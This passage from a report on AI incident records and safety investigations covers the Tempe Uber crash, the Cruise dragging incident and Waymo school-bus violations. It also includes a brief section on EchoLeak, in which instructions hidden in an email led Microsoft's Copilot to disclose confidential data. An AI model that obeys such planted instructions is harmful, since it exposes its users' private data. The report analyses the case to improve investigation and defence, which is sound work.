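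| Data inputs (CSETv0) | Cameras and traffic patterns* | Mainly lidar, with cameras and satellite positioning |
| Subdomain (MIT) | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness* | No clear alternative |
| Entity, intent and timing (MIT) | Human, unintentional, post-deployment* | No change |
| Technical fault (GMF) | Potential: could only stop and wait | Still potential |
| Mechanism (Hoffmann) | Unclear | Failure of human oversight |
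| Severity (Agarwal and Nene) | Low | No change |
| Cause (Agarwal and Nene) | None fits | Human-related AI error |

The harm labels hardly change, because a dented panel is easy to report. But one press account in the AI Incident Database described no visible damage, although the NTSB's investigators measured the gap where the panel had shifted. An annotator who read only the press account might have recorded a near miss.

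The labels for cause change more. In CSETv0, "robustness" means that a system operated unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs, while "assurance" means that people could not adequately monitor or control it. Safety engineers use "assurance" more broadly. The NTSB's finding about the attendant fits "assurance" better. The sensor label changes because the shuttle detected obstacles mainly by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Someone searching the AIID's labels for lidar incidents would miss this one.

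Based on the press reports, MIT's "human" label referred only to the lorry driver. The label stays the same after the investigation, but it also covers the attendant and whoever decided where to keep the controller.

Some labels could change without new evidence, because another annotator could reasonably have chosen differently on the day of the shuttle crash. The AIID labels the shuttle's autonomy "high", which CSETv0 reserves for systems with no human involved in carrying out the action, yet Digital Trends had already mentioned the attendant. The AIID also labels the deployment as outside the public sector, although CSETv0 gives public transport as an example of public-sector use and the city helped to run the trial.

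The NTSB's findings also change the lesson. The shuttle already had a horn, which one press account in the AI Incident Database suggested giving the attendant, but the attendant needed the controller to sound it. Keolis addressed this by telling attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

### How reliable the labels are

CSET's researchers repeatedly revised their definitions, examples and procedures to reduce disagreement between annotators. *Lessons for Editors* reports that this helped but did not eliminate disagreement, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds. Intangible harm is especially difficult to classify because an annotator may be unable to tell whether it happened or was only possible. The paper doesn't report how often annotators disagreed.

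A useful figure for agreement between annotators would have to allow for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, does this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. If each annotator calls 90% of incidents unintentional and the rest intentional, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33.

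MIT gives no such figure for the language-model classifier behind its tracker, which the company Arcola AI built and runs. MIT says the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and promises an article with the details. If experts often disagree with each other, this is a low standard. The comparison may also favour the classifier, since a consensus smooths out individual experts' mistakes and is usually easier to match than one person's judgement. MIT advises users to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to check them with further analysis.

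In *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues used a language model to label how companies and authorities responded to incidents. They collected 9,705 news articles from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and found responses to classify in 6,893 of them. The 32 labels included incident investigation, restrictions on a system's features, and denial of responsibility. They reviewed 300 randomly chosen texts by hand and improved their instructions to the model until they were satisfied with the results.

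Varying the instructions changed the share of labels in each category by only 1–3%. That is reassuring for studying overall trends, but less so for relying on a single record. If case A is labeled an investigation and case B a denial under one version of the instructions, and the labels are swapped under another, the totals stay the same even though both records change.

In 2024, the AIID held more than 750 incidents, but only 214 had labels from CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 had GMF labels. Two years later, Sidhu and colleagues wrote that nobody had applied any of the database's taxonomies to all of it. CSET's researchers also did not choose their original cases at random, so the proportions among those cases may not hold for the rest of the database. MIT says it rates every AIID incident on its severity scale, which would give much wider coverage, but there are no published accuracy figures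 for those ratings.

For now, people can use labels to find cases, but they should read a case's sources before drawing a lesson from it. They should also search without the labels, since a search for the label "failure of human oversight" would miss any case first reported as a passing driver's fault.

### What another sector needs from a record

In January 2026, another driverless shuttle crashed during a test in Singapore. According to the OECD's *Self-Driving Shuttle Collides with Road Divider During Human Takeover in Singapore* (2026), whose summary was written by a language model, the system detected an object and prompted the operator to take control. The operator did so, but the shuttle hit a road divider. As in Las Vegas, the crash damaged property but injured no one.

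A harm taxonomy would give the Las Vegas and Singapore cases much the same labels, but the lesson from Las Vegas would not have prevented the Singapore crash. In Las Vegas the attendant could not reach the controls in time, while in Singapore the operator had already taken over. To tell whether an old case applies to a new system, an engineer needs to know the system's task, its operating conditions, the role of the people around it, and which safeguard failed.

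Existing taxonomies cover a system's task best. GMF records the system's goal, and Agarwal and Nene's schema has a field for its purpose. But the label needs to be general enough to apply outside the original sector. A search for "passenger shuttle" would return incidents with other shuttles, while a search for "moves on a fixed path among people and vehicles" would also return those with a warehouse robot or a tram.

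Operating conditions are harder to find. CSET's taxonomy includes questions about the conditions in which harm occurred, but an engineer also needs to know the conditions the system was designed for. The Las Vegas shuttle could operate by itself only on a mapped route and could not steer around an obstacle. Its licence barred it from operating in fog, snow and ice. The crash happened in clear weather on the mapped route, so the system failed within its limits. Agarwal and Nene include a field for the location but none for these limits.

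The existing labels for human involvement are too coarse. CSETv0 has three levels of autonomy, MIT has a "human" label, and Hoffmann has a category for failed oversight. The OECD's common reporting framework is more detailed, but a designer of another system also needs to know what the person was supposed to do, how much time they had, and whether they had the means to do it. For example, the Las Vegas attendant had a few seconds to act and did not have a controller.

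None of these taxonomies has a separate field for the safeguard that failed. In Las Vegas, the automatic braking and the emergency stop both worked, but manual control did not. Keolis had told the federal road safety regulator that trained drivers would be able to take control if needed. The attendant told NTSB investigators that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was also company policy.

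If incident records had a field for the failed safeguard, a grid operator planning to let an AI system switch power lines could search for "manual control out of reach" and find the shuttle incident. The AIID uses a program to suggest similar incidents by comparing wording, and for the shuttle it suggests only incidents involving other road vehicles. Annotators could rarely fill in such a field with confidence from news stories, but they could follow GMF and mark the failed safeguard as "potential" until an investigator confirms it.

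## How an investigation finds the gap in a safety argument

To confirm which safeguard failed, an investigator needs access to the system, its logs and the people who worked with it. An incident's label is not enough, even when it names a technical cause.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses an example from earlier research in which a self-driving vehicle crashes twice, once after braking unexpectedly and once after misreading a stop sign. If a taxonomy attributed both crashes to "distribution shift", meaning that the road differed from the training data, an engineer would not learn from it that the car had trouble with stop signs.

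### Ways of looking for a cause

In the simplest method, the investigator traces a causal chain backwards from the harm, asking at each step what had to happen for the next event to follow. For example, a car hit a cyclist because it did not brake, and it did not brake because its camera failed to detect her in the glare. This is a good way to reconstruct events, but the chain has no natural end, so the investigator has to decide where to stop and may be tempted to stop at a broken part or a careless person.

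Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped found the field of system safety, objects to relying on such chains because, she argues, they isolate technical faults and operators' errors and overlook the conditions that produced them (Dobbe, 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*). She treats safety as a matter of constraints, or rules about what a system must never do, such as driving on towards a person in its path. Investigators using her method of accident analysis, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), ask which control should have enforced the constraint at each level, from the component through the operator and the company to the regulator, and why it did not.

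A controller in this sense can be a program, a person or a government agency. Dobbe says it needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a correct model of the process it controls. For example, a supervisor who has to keep test drivers off their phones needs a rule against phones, the power to enforce it, a way to see the drivers, and a realistic idea of how people behave after hours in a car that drives itself. Leveson argues that accidents often happen because the controller's model does not match the process.

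In 2022, Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, analysed public reports on the first death of a pedestrian in a self-driving car crash. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that he identified 24 sources of risk under five headings: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Engineers are most likely to forget the epistemic risks, which concern knowledge. A company may have the right equipment and rules and still not know what its system does on the road.

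Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for AI agents. They distinguish system factors, which come from how developers built the agent, from contextual factors, such as its task, its tools and the information it receives. These factors lead to visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act, which they call cognitive errors. The term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

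The main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and Copilot would disclose confidential data without the user doing anything.

| Factor | In EchoLeak | Data an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software around the model did not filter out the hidden instructions | System prompts, component logs, documentation and records of changes |
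| Contextual | The email was in an inbox that Copilot could read | User prompts, outside material the agent read, and details of its tools and permissions |
| Cognitive error | Copilot may have taken the instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway | The model's reasoning traces, responses and actions |

The public advisories do not show which of the two cognitive errors occurred, and each needs a different remedy. Even the reasoning traces might not show this, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. The data may also have been deleted by the time anyone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic deleted most inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, and that some business customers had agreements under which developers kept nothing. They recommend that developers keep full logs for longer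 when an agent does risky work, such as handling money.

### The death in Tempe

The crash that Macrae studied happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster in San Diego, identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

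The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is one of the most complete public records of an AI failure. It uses the car's own data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The car detected objects by radar, cameras and lidar, classified each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
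|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
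| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room to steer around it, so the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, when she was about 107 metres away. Simple arithmetic suggests that the car could have stopped in about 41 metres, even within the software's limits on braking. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, which it needed to calculate that she was crossing the road. Without that record, it predicted her path from how objects of her current class usually move. It predicted that a bicycle in a lane would continue along the lane, and it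 treated an "other" object as stationary.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Even if the software had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict their path only from their observed speed and direction, and only if their classification stayed the same.

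### Why the car did not brake

When a collision was 1.2 seconds away, the software began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second while it checked the danger and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber had added this pause to keep the car from braking violently when the system detected dangers that did not exist. That concern may have had some basis, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months.

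After the pause, the software braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) with about 22 metres to go, and the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. Braking that hard at once would have cut the speed at impact to an estimated √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 metres per second (18 mph). But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, full braking took 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach, which was longer than the time left, so removing the pause alone would have achieved only part of this reduction. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and raised the limit on build-up to 20 metres per second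 cubed, which cut the time to reach full braking to about a third of a second.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the test itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have avoided her less often. After the crash, Uber removed the conflict by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system had priority, and it left the factory braking on.

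### The operator

The operator was the main protection in an emergency. Uber's rules required her to watch the road and keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's route and let her record unusual events. The tablet's log contained no such activity. Police obtained streaming service records showing that her account had played a television show throughout the trip, and the camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it.

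The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator probably could have avoided hitting Herzberg or reduced the impact. The streetlights were bright enough that a police officer driving slowly along the same road four nights later could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. But once the operator was distracted, the car didn't alert her in time. It sounded no alarm when its software began to hold back braking, and the alarm it did sound left her a fifth of a second to react.

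The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. An annotator could correctly reduce that finding to the label "human". In Leveson's view, as Dobbe explains it, an operator's error is a product of the setting, so the way to reduce errors is to change the setting. Uber had reason to plan for an operator who watches television at work, because it had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB also describes long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, its term for the way people stop watching a machine that usually works.

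### The company and the regulators

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried one person to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars with the same staff. The company called this an operational decision. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations held the safety manager's duties. A proposal from operations therefore did not need approval from a separate safety department.

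Cameras filmed every operator, but supervisors usually checked the video only after someone reported a problem. Uber could not tell investigators how often it made such checks, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Nobody outside the company had to approve the tests, and Arizona did not require an application. An order the governor signed 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement, but the state had no process for checking it. Companies that put an operator in the car did not have to submit anything, so the state, like Uber, was relying on the operator. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited companies to publish a voluntary safety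 self-assessment covering 12 topics, which did not need the agency's approval. Uber submitted its first in November 2018, nearly eight months after the death.

A CAST analysis examines each of these levels, and applying the four conditions shows that they failed in different ways. The software could observe Herzberg but had a wrong model of how people cross roads. The supervisors could have observed the operator through the camera but seldom did. Arizona had not set up any means of observation.

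### The claims that failed

Uber had no formal safety plan or published safety case, but its tests still relied on assumptions about safety. We can use the investigation to write down those assumptions as the claims a safety case would have needed.

| Claim on which safety depended | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|
| The car can predict the path of anyone who may cross its route | The design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk |
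| The car follows an object's movement even when it is unsure what the object is | Each new classification erased the record of movement |
| In an emergency, the car brakes in time to prevent or soften a crash | The software waited a second, then slowed gradually if it could not prevent the crash |
| Switching off Volvo's emergency braking removes no protection | Uber did not replace all of its functions |
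| The operator is watching and will take over | She looked down for a third of the trip |
| One operator can do the work of two safely | The change gave the operator more to do and removed a second pair of eyes |
| Supervisors will notice an operator who does not watch the road | They rarely checked the recordings |
| Someone independent has examined these claims | No authority required it |

Herzberg would probably have survived if any one of several claims had held, so "the cause" depends on who is asking. A court may care most about the operator, while a company planning a different system will learn more from the other rows.

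### Five gaps to look for elsewhere

Most of these claims mention cars, so they need rewording before they can apply to a power grid or a drone. They can be grouped into five broader assurance gaps. The ordering is this report's own, not taken from the NTSB or the frameworks described above.

1. The conditions of use were incomplete. Uber limited its tests by speed, type of road and weather, and allowed them at any hour. It did not settle whether the car had to cope with people crossing between junctions. Such people were not hard to find. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city later counted 66 pedestrians in a day on that stretch, although a concert nearby had probably raised the number.
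2. Testing had missed a rare combination of ordinary things. Herzberg was on foot, beside a bicycle with no reflectors on its wheels, at night, crossing several lanes. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the software still erased an object's history whenever its classification changed.
3. A person had to rescue the system without the time or the means. Tempe fits this only in part, because an attentive operator would have had time. The Las Vegas shuttle is a purer case, since its attendant was paying attention but did not have the controller. In both, the company counted on a person without making sure that the person could and would act.
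4. People changed the system without a fresh look at its safety. Removing the second operator was one such change. It might have been acceptable in a car with working emergency braking and a camera that detected inattention, but the test car had neither.
5. Monitoring could not detect a failure or explain it. In Tempe the second half of this was no problem, because the car had recorded nearly everything. The first half was, because nobody looked at the recordings in time. With AI agents it may be the other way round: a user notices the harm at once, but the logs that would explain it no longer exist.

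The gaps overlap, so a finding may fit more than one. The loss of the second operator, for example, belongs under both the third and the fourth. An investigator can still use the list as a set of questions.

### Where AI assurance might go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) have spent decades on the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft controls. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they see three main ways for AI assurance to fail: it may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims to the public and others with a stake in them.

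All three failures can be found in Tempe. Uber put effort into preventing needless braking but too little into handling people who cross between junctions. Its rule against phones addressed a real risk, but occasional video checks were too weak to enforce it. People in Tempe shared the road with the cars without having seen any argument that this was safe. But all three are ways of doing assurance badly, and in Tempe much of the assurance work had not been done at all, which is a simpler failure.

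Their account of ordinary safety engineering is a sharper test. They describe it in eight steps:

1. describe the environment;
2. state what the system must do in it;
3. look for hazards;
4. write safety requirements that deal with them;
5. check that the requirements really cover every hazard, which is called requirements validation;
6. specify how the system will work;
7. build it, and verify that it meets the specification and the requirements;
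8. put the whole argument into an assurance case, a broader term for a safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby state that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in verification. They trace the crashes that did occur to failures in requirements validation, and often in the steps before it. They argue that the Boeing 737 MAX's software did what its designers had specified, but that the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

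In most of the Tempe findings, the car did what Uber's engineers had designed it to do. It discarded the history, delayed the braking and sounded the alarm late, and it reported no fault in any sensor or system during the trip. More testing against the specification would have confirmed that all of this worked as designed.

By contrast, no engineer specified that the system should classify a woman as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby expect verification to be hard for systems that learn from data, because nobody fully understands how such a system reaches a particular result. They recommend surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can check thoroughly. One such part is a guard, which monitors the main system and intervenes when that system is about to cross a safety limit. Volvo's emergency braking, which was already in the car, could have served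 as a guard.

They also recommend writing doubts, known as defeaters, into the safety case, where engineers must either refute them or openly accept the risk that remains. For the claim that the car can predict the path of anyone who may cross its route, an obvious defeater is that people cross between junctions. Uber's operators could have raised this doubt. They told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber had not prepared its software for this, although its own training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for people crossing.

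One crash cannot confirm a general theory. Bloomfield and Rushby were also writing mainly about general-purpose AI models, which are harder to assure than a test car because their developers may not know where customers will use them. In that case, whoever builds the final application has to carry out the first five steps.

### Hindsight and overfitting

An investigator who knows that someone has died will look for deficiencies, and a company division with over 1,000 employees will always have some. Other companies may have had the same weaknesses and no deaths. Dobbe warns of this hindsight bias in judgements of operators, where investigators ask what the person did wrong and neglect what made sense at the time. It can also affect judgements of engineers and managers.

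One safeguard against hindsight is to count only what people could have known before the crash. Several warnings meet that standard: operators kept meeting jaywalkers, supervisors had caught 18 people with phones, and Uber had switched off Volvo's braking on purpose. But other evidence available at the time was reassuring. Records showed no pedestrian injuries on that stretch of road over ten years, and only two of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars were cases where the test car hit something. A manager who relied on accident figures in early 2018 would have found little cause for alarm, even though talking to the operators would have revealed plenty.

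Hindsight also makes it hard to say how much each weakness contributed. Measuring the effect of removing the second operator would require comparing many test programmes with one operator and many with two, including programmes that never had a serious crash. The NTSB investigated one programme, and its findings are good evidence that these gaps can combine to kill someone, but they do not show how common the gaps are or which is the most dangerous.

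A separate problem is overfitting, a term from statistics for when a model matches old data too closely and so predicts new data badly. A company can likewise prevent a repeat of its last accident but remain exposed to a different one. When Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking in time. But the engineers already knew what the software needed to detect, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that this version contained other changes, some of which Uber had planned before the crash. The replay therefore does not show which change made the difference, or how the car would respond to someone in a wheelchair.

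Uber also reported that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms. By then, it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. The pause was meant to prevent violent braking at the higher speeds, so the result is weak evidence about whether the change would be safe on the road where Herzberg died.

The wording of a lesson affects how widely it can be applied. "Recognise people who push bicycles" would prevent little beyond a repeat of the Tempe crash, and "improve the safety culture" gives an engineer nothing to test. "A change of classification must not erase the record of movement" describes how the software failed, and a team building a tram or a warehouse robot can check whether its own software breaks that rule. The five gaps need a similar check against accidents other than those they were drawn from. Not all five will appear in every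 accident, since the Las Vegas shuttle was hit while operating within the conditions its makers had set.

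## What failures of automated transport have shown

Transport has the most complete public record of AI failures, and most of it comes from American roads. US companies have to report many crashes of automated vehicles to the government, whether or not the press covered them. A company that finds a safety defect has to file a public recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also investigates a few cases, with access to the vehicle's data and the people involved. An engineer can therefore often compare a company's, a regulator's and an independent investigator's accounts of the same failure and see where they disagree.

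### The Standing General Order

The compulsory crash reports go to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, under its Standing General Order. NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 because, under its older rules, a manufacturer reported a fatal crash only if someone had already alleged a defect, and the reports did not show which vehicles could drive themselves. The order now names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), in which the agency argues for keeping the scheme.

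The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all of the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current deadlines.

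| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage over $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
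| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| No collision | No report | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA extended the deadline because its staff often took several days to follow up anyway, and because most companies contact the agency directly after a notable crash. For example, Waymo told NHTSA on 23 January 2026 that one of its cars had hit a child that day near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California (NHTSA, 2026). The formal report followed five days later, on 28 January, and NHTSA opened an investigation at once.

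The consumer group Consumer Reports criticised a different part of the 2025 amendment, which ended the requirement to report Level 2 crashes whose only reportable result was a tow. It wanted NHTSA to address underreporting instead of cutting requirements. NHTSA received 14 comments when it proposed to renew the scheme in 2026. Most supported renewal but asked for changes, and the agency left the order unchanged.

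### What the crash reports can and cannot show

Crash reports can lead to a recall fairly quickly. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to slow for stopped ones, even though each car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Together, the crashes showed a pattern that investigators would have struggled to see in a single minor collision. By 20 August, Avride had filed a recall covering 223 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

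The reports are much less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to get the mileage elsewhere, usually from the company. Several reports may also describe the same crash, and some companies hear about crashes much sooner than others. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and receives their data almost immediately, while a manufacturer of a Level 2 system may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

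This probably explains why NHTSA forecasts more reportable crashes a year for automated driving systems (about 5,425) than for Level 2 systems (about 3,704), although millions of cars have Level 2 and only a few thousand are robotaxis. The forecasts are planning estimates for paperwork, not counts of crashes that have happened.

Actual counts are easier to find for particular places and companies. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) gives 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October. Waymo put many more cars on the road in that time. The Waymo car was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes, and more than 80% caused no apparent injury. These counts may slightly understate the growth since 2024, because companies no longer have to report some very minor crashes.

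The number of crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis rose from 22 in July 2026 to 43 in the autumn, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with the help of AI. All 43 are in NHTSA's file on automated driving, and four of them involved the Cybercab, which Tesla designed as a robotaxi. Another four Cybercab crashes are in the separate Level 2 file because a test driver was supervising. One of these happened at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, and a person who read only the automated driving file would miss it and find only Cybercab crashes at 5 mph or less.

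Tesla also withheld its written accounts of those four test crashes as confidential. The order lets a company request confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. An engineer in another sector would need the last two most, because they show the conditions in which the system failed and what it did.

### A robotaxi drags a pedestrian

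On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) controlled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Cruise. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Fortune (2024), the car moved because its software classified the crash as a side collision and began to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after most side collisions, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view but that the software did not keep track of her.

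The assurance gap was therefore in a rule that engineers had written to make the car safer. The rule depended on an unstated assumption that the car could locate everyone after a collision. That assumption is least likely to hold just after a crash, which can damage sensors and put people where detectors are not designed to find them. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash of this kind. Designers of warehouse robots could apply this lesson by requiring a robot to confirm that nobody is trapped before it moves away from a collision.

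Cruise's account of the crash to regulators turned one failure into a company crisis. Its staff met officials in the following days and intended to play the full video each time, but connection problems sometimes interrupted it. They never pointed out that the car had dragged the woman. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) reports that the staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself", and that two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss. Cruise also gave journalists an incomplete video because it wanted to draw attention to the driver who had hit her first. California suspended the company's driverless permit before the end of the month.

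These details come from a 195-page report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired. The firm called Cruise's dealings with regulators passive and nontransparent, but said the evidence did not show that its staff intended to deceive them. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that both companies were the firm's clients and that the report leaves out GM's internal discussions. Luu compared the report with five news stories about it and suspected that four were written by people who had not read it. A database entry based on those stories would have repeated their mistakes.

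The authorities later judged Cruise more harshly than the law firm had. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that had left out the dragging. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The Standing General Order had required Cruise to report the crash, but NHTSA needed the video to find out about the dragging.

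### Robotaxis pass stopped school buses

The Standing General Order did not apply to the failures around school buses, because none of them caused a collision. NHTSA instead learned from a media report that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. It opened an investigation in October, as its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows.

The news led the Austin school district to check the cameras on its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found Waymo vehicles had illegally passed its buses 20 times since the first week of classes in August. Its bus drivers had not reported any of these violations. Education Week (2026) quotes the Los Angeles school district as saying it had no documented violations, which was also true of Austin before it checked its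 video.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing for its December recall. A long-standing feature kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to make room. The first known case was on 22 September, a few days after most of the fleet had received the release.

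Both features could work as designed and still cause the failure together. The claim that the car would wait until the bus withdrew its stop arm had been true but no longer was. Uber also made a change without reassessing safety when it removed the second operator in Tempe, but in that case people knew that something important had changed. Waymo's engineers had changed a prediction method that had no obvious connection with school buses. To catch the failure, they would have had to repeat the school bus tests after every release that changed prediction.

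The software fix made Waymo's cars prioritise waiting for a school bus over making room for it. Waymo sent it to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, as the Austin school district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered the update sufficient and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

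The violations continued. Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk1370, a local radio station, reported another on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo completed the fix.

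The NTSB's preliminary account of the case on 12 January suggests one reason. The car stopped for the bus, then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but this sequence differs from the one Waymo described in the recall. A software fix for the conflict between waiting and making room would not correct a remote worker's wrong answer.

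The recalled defect may also not explain all of the earlier cases. Austin's count begins in August, a month before the first event that Waymo linked to the defect. If some of those passings happened before 22 September, the cars probably had another weakness that the company had not identified. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem, and expects the NTSB to take one to two years to complete its final report.

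Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a car is cited only if someone sees the violation or a camera films it. Austin recorded thousands of school bus violations that school year, and human drivers committed the vast majority, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Nobody has published how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped bus, so the counts do not show which is more likely to pass one illegally.

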